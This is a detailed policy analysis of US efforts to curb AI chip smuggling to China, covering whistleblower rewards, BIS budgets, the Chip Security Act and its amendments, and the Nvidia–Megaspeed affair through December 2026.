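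By late 2024 the SEC had awarded $2.2 billion to 444 people. Grunewald and Fist infer that the programme contributed to penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. The total would be about $7.3 billion if every award had been 30 percent of the penalty, and $22 billion if every award had been 10 percent.

The range shows that the SEC collected a great deal of money in cases where informants helped, but not how much it would have collected without them. It is also weak evidence about export cases, because the SEC deals largely with companies that do business in American markets and can be made to pay, while many chip smugglers are small firms in Asia.

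### Objections to the rewards

Large rewards could attract false or exaggerated reports. Grunewald responds that the SEC makes informants swear their information is true and bars people who file frivolous reports from filing again. People could also stage a violation to claim the reward, but they would lose money if they had to pay the fine themselves, since a $10 million fine would earn them at most $3 million. An employee could still profit by leading an employer into a violation, although Grunewald knows of no such case under similar programmes.

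Companies also fear that employees will go straight to the government instead of raising a problem internally. The SEC reduces this risk by rewarding people who report to their employer first, and BIS could copy that rule.

Slow review is a more serious problem. Few people will risk their careers for a reward that may take ten years to arrive, and long delays have weakened other whistleblower programmes. BIS could use the fund to hire reviewers, but the fund would have no money until fines came in. Grunewald thinks existing fines are enough to get it started within a year or two, since BIS cases have produced a median of $13 million a year, adjusted for inflation, since 1996. Even with money, BIS would need investigators to follow up on good reports, and its agents already have too many cases.

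The hardest cases are those where the violator and the informant are both abroad. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* argues that many of the relevant companies have American offices, assets or business partners. The large server makers do, but a shell company set up for one order does not. If BIS can't collect a fine from the shell company, an informant who exposes it gets nothing.

The protections are also weaker abroad, since the ban on retaliation would apply to US employers and do little for a technician in a Malaysian data centre. Grunewald and Fist suggest making it easier for informants to get S visas, which allow foreign witnesses to stay in the United States. Anonymity would matter more than any legal remedy for someone inside China, where the security services might treat informing as a crime.

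### Lawsuits by private citizens

Qui tam lawsuits would give informants another option if BIS is too busy to act. An informant could sue the violator on the government's behalf instead of giving BIS information and waiting. The Justice Department can take over the case, and if it declines, the informant can continue alone. If the suit succeeds, the department decides the informant's share, much as under the whistleblower programme.

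The proposal copies the False Claims Act, an 1863 law against defrauding the government. In fiscal 2022, qui tam suits, which private parties file on the government's behalf, made up about 70 percent of cases under that law and about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered.

Export cases would probably be harder for a private person to win than fraud cases. The government has usually paid the defendant in a fraud case and has records of the payment, but the key documents in a smuggling case may be with a broker in Malaysia and a buyer in China. Private suits would be most useful against American sellers whose staff have copies of the relevant emails.

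The legal basis is also uncertain. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that qui tam suits under the False Claims Act are unconstitutional, and the case was on appeal when Grunewald wrote about it in June 2025.

### Would a bigger budget pay for itself?

Grunewald and Fist want Congress to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million, and they argue that fines could cover the extra $122 million. The maximum fine is about $60,000 a chip, twice the price of an H100. Fining smugglers that amount for 2,100 chips a year, less than 2 percent of the number they estimate were smuggled in 2024, would raise $126 million. BIS's formal request was actually for $303 million, and fines on about 1,900 chips would cover that increase.

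The number of chips is modest, but collecting $122 million from 2,100 chips would require fines of about $58,000 a chip, or 97 percent of the maximum at list price. BIS does sometimes impose the maximum, as it did in February 2026 when it fined Applied Materials $252 million over exports of chipmaking equipment. But Seagate's $300 million fine was only about 27 percent of its $1.1 billion in sales to Huawei. At that rate, BIS would collect about $8,200 per H100 and would need to fine sales of nearly 15,000 chips a year to reach $122 million.

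The size of the fine also matters for deterrence. A smuggler with a 30 percent markup loses money on average if the chance of paying the maximum fine is above 15 percent. A fine at Seagate's rate would be smaller than the markup, even if the smuggler were certain to pay it.

BIS also has to collect the fines it imposes. A Malaysian shell company may have no American assets and may no longer exist by the time BIS finds it, and collecting from a foreign firm may require help from its government. The largest fines have fallen on companies with a lot to lose in the United States. ZTE, which faced penalties of $1.19 billion, is a Chinese telecoms company, but it depended on American parts. To recover $122 million a year from chip smuggling, BIS would mostly have to fine server makers and distributors, and show that they had broken the rules themselves.

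According to Peters, enforcement in fiscal 2025 cost $87 million and produced $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, about three times its cost. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that agents bring in three to ten times what they cost, as Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) reports.

But a few huge cases dominate the totals. The Applied Materials fine accounts for nearly all of the $258 million in civil penalties that BIS imposed in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026. According to BIS's budget request, each special agent has generated an average of $3.3 million in penalties a year since 2012. But in fiscal 2024, civil and criminal fines came to about $11.5 million, or roughly $77,000 for each of its 150 or so agents. The long-run average is therefore a poor guide to how much the 193 additional agents BIS requested for 2026 would bring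 in.

The paper also predicts that the whistleblower programme will pay for itself, but any share of a fine paid to informants would not go to the Treasury. If informants received 30 percent of every fine, BIS would need to impose the maximum fine on about 2,900 chips, rather than 2,100, to leave $122 million for the Treasury.

Money may not have been the only constraint. Kessler testified that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, while its enforcement funding hardly changed. Some former officials told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that BIS's failures came more from its culture, as part of a department that promotes exports, than from a lack of resources. The rise in penalties fits that view, but a few large settlements could account for it, and agents may have started those cases years earlier.

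A stronger case for the budget is that it could prevent smuggling, although prevention brings in no fines. If the extra $122 million stopped a tenth of the 140,000 chips in the paper's median estimate, the cost would be about $8,700 per chip stopped. If only 15,000 chips were smuggled in a year, stopping a tenth of them would cost about $81,000 per chip. The money would also help BIS enforce its other controls.

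## How Congress, the administration and industry responded

By December 5, 2026, none of the six recommendations was fully in force. Most had advanced in some form, and two depended largely on bills that Congress had only a few weeks left to pass.

| Recommendation | Status | Main developments |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough checks on buyers | Partly adopted | Nvidia tightened some of its own checks; the Commerce Department now requires licences for five more countries |
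| Notice of sales and movements | Not adopted | A pending bill would allow a register but not require one |
| Location verification | Partly adopted | Nvidia requires it of some foreign cloud companies; the Chip Security Act is pending |
| Joint work with intelligence agencies | Endorsed | The White House recommended it in July 2025 |
| Whistleblower rewards and qui tam lawsuits | Pending | The Senate passed a bill on rewards in May 2026 |
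| $313 million for BIS | Partly adopted | Enforcement funding rose, but by much less than the paper wanted |

### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with seven cosponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the two texts and shows that the bill was by then much less demanding than the original. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a third version for the House's defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

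| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | One of several mechanisms | One of several mechanisms |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS when a check fails | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
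| Requiring stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds suitable | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

The mechanisms include on-site audits, attestations from companies that Commerce considers reliable, and timed pings. Commerce would choose among them and could vary the choice by region and company. It might demand pings in Malaysia, for example, and accept attestations from an American cloud company that runs its own data centres. That flexibility is sensible, but it would let a reluctant department accept the weakest option everywhere. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming has time to replace missing chips with decoys.

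Making the reports optional is a bigger concession than extending the deadlines. Under the June text, a company would not have to tell BIS if several hundred of its customers' chips stopped responding, unless Commerce required it to in the final rule.

If the president signed the June version in late December 2026, Commerce would have until July 2027 to tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to use, until September to propose rules and until December to finish them. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030. The requirement would apply to chips exported after the rule took effect, and to older ones only when someone resold or moved them abroad, so it would do little about the chips smugglers already have.

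The June text also lets Commerce waive the requirements, but only if it finds that they unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security interests, and that existing export-control powers cannot deal with the volume of foreign chips outside the rules. The third finding would be plausible only if foreign rivals were selling AI chips in large numbers.

### The defence bill

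Supporters tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July 2026, Senate negotiators planned to include the Chip Security Act in a package of changes to the Senate's version of the NDAA, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would impose an 18-month ban, cut from two years in an earlier draft, on selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwells. The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. That week, Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the NDAA because of its cost and the Iran war.

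The delay gave opponents more time. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that in September the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the China chip provisions. By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee.

On December 3, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed to attach all three bills to the defense bill, and that they expected to release the final text within days. That text will determine whether companies must report failed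 checks.

The three bills looked likely to pass. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in the Council's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that he expected Congress to pass them by the end of the year. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected President Trump to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

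### Whistleblowers and money

The U.S. Senate passed an amended version of the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act on May 20, 2026, by unanimous consent, which requires only that no senator object. The bill is not one of the three that leaders agreed to attach to the NDAA. If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. As introduced, the bill would reward informants but not allow qui tam lawsuits, so it would meet only half of the paper's fifth recommendation.

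BIS's enforcement funding rose by $35 million in fiscal 2026, less than a third of the increase Grunewald and Fist wanted for the whole bureau. Still, the number of officers overseas roughly doubled, which addresses one of Grunewald and Fist's main complaints. The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would give enforcement alone nearly as much as they had wanted for the entire bureau.

### What the administration did

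The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, six weeks after the paper. The plan recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern, and starting a new effort by Commerce and intelligence officials to enforce the chip controls. It did not commit the administration to adopting location verification, but Huizenga used it to argue that the Chip Security Act carries out the administration's own policy.

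In August 2025, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they considered likely to be diverted. A hidden tracker can help build a case against a particular smuggler. But covert tracking can't replace checks on every exported chip, because officials have to suspect a shipment before it leaves, and smugglers who know about the practice can search for the device.

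In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved customers in China. This weakened part of the case for measures against smuggling, because a company that can buy an H200 legally has less reason to pay a smuggler's markup. But Nvidia still cannot sell its Blackwell chips there, which are a generation ahead. Beijing has also put up its own barriers to legal imports, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026), so some Chinese buyers may still turn to smugglers even for chips that Washington would license.

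The H200 decision also makes it harder to ask other countries for help. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reports that by late November 2026, documents showed the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. Malaysian officials could reasonably wonder why they should spend money keeping H200s out of China when Washington approves their sale.

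The administration took its strongest step on November 16, 2026, when it issued a rule requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule also barred China from renting large quantities of chips that it is not allowed to buy.

The licence requirement for those five countries goes further than the notices Grunewald and Fist proposed, because BIS learns about the buyer before the chips leave rather than after the sale. The 2,400 H100s that went through Malaysia would have needed a licence, but to stop them BIS would have had to recognise that the buyer was a shell company, despite its website and rented data centre. Smugglers can also route chips through other countries. C4ADS also traced restricted chips through India, which is not one of the five.

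### The Nvidia affair

On November 8, 2026, Jensen Huang admitted to an extramarital affair. Reports identified the woman as Alice Huang, an executive at the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, whom the US government believes spied for China, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*. The two are not related. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23 after Trump assured it that he was not a security risk.

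The affair is not evidence of smuggling, and the case against Megaspeed is older and separate. Commerce investigators began examining the company in 2024, and no charges were public by December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed in late November over concerns that it helped move Nvidia chips to China illegally.

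In a statement for a closed session with House members on December 1, Huang said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senators pressed him on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but McGuire describes his answers as evasive.

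Megaspeed's history is more relevant to the paper than the affair is. McGuire, drawing partly on New York Times reporting, describes how it became a customer. In October 2023, Commerce barred chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Three weeks later, a newly formed Singaporean company took over Megaspeed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then got a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips.

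Checks like those the paper recommends would have raised serious questions about Megaspeed, but they might not have stopped the sales, because the company had the money and the rules then allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. A seller would have had to look past the corporate papers and ask who controlled the company.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying it. One possible supplier is Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, which can buy chips without a licence because the controls do not cover Chinese firms inside the United States. This supports the paper's argument that Nvidia should impose the same checks on the companies that resell its chips, since blocking a buyer achieves little if the buyer can go to another supplier.

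The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter saying that sales to a named customer need a licence. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed. If so, BIS investigated for about two years without using a power that required no new law and very little money. The department says it acted "strictly by the book".

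The scandal probably helped the chip bills, but they already had support. The unanimous committee vote came seven months before the scandal, and the Senate package came four months before it. Scott endorsed the bills on the day he questioned Huang, which suggests that the scandal removed the last obstacle, though he may already have been moving that way. The outcome was still uncertain that morning, when Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was at most a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

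### The arguments over new rules

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues that a country exporting advanced chips needs to be confident that they will not reach the Chinese military. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, says the Chip Security Act would also protect American jobs and industry.

Supporters also argue that if Commerce could verify where chips were, it could allow larger and faster shipments to countries it now treats with suspicion. The June text directs the department to recommend such changes, but the department is not obliged to make them.

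Opponents reply that American companies would bear costs that foreign competitors would not. They doubt that tracking is feasible and fear that extra conditions will push buyers towards other suppliers. Few suppliers can match Nvidia today, so most buyers would probably accept a cheap location check, but that could change. For this reason, the June text would have Commerce assess foreign chips every year. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in November for a defence bill that left the AI chip industry alone.

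Huang has long objected to the controls themselves, arguing that they push China to develop its own chips and deprive American companies of a huge market. If he is right, better enforcement would make these problems worse, even if the six recommendations worked as intended. But Beijing already favours domestic suppliers and obstructs legal imports, so lifting the controls would not necessarily win the market back. Those suppliers also remain well behind Nvidia, so smuggled chips still give Chinese developers something they can't easily get at home.

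### Agreement or influence?

The trade publication Export Compliance Daily described most of the paper's proposals within about a week, in *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*. But much of the response that followed had begun independently of the paper. The budget figure came from the White House, senators introduced the whistleblower bill in April 2025, and in May Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act and BIS published its warning signs for exporters.

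Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records a month before Nvidia blocked Megaspeed. That request is a likelier reason for the block than the paper, which came out the same month as the block. The paper may have strengthened support for these measures, and Grunewald and Fist's 2023 work may have influenced them earlier. The paper's clearest influence is on other researchers, since ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on its estimate.

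The reporting rule for sales and movements is the best test of the response to the recommendations, because Grunewald and Fist drafted its text. BIS could have adopted it without waiting for Congress but had not done so 18 months later. The nearest equivalent is a clause in Huizenga's June amendment that would allow, but not require, Commerce to record where each exported chip is and who uses it, and to make companies supply that information.
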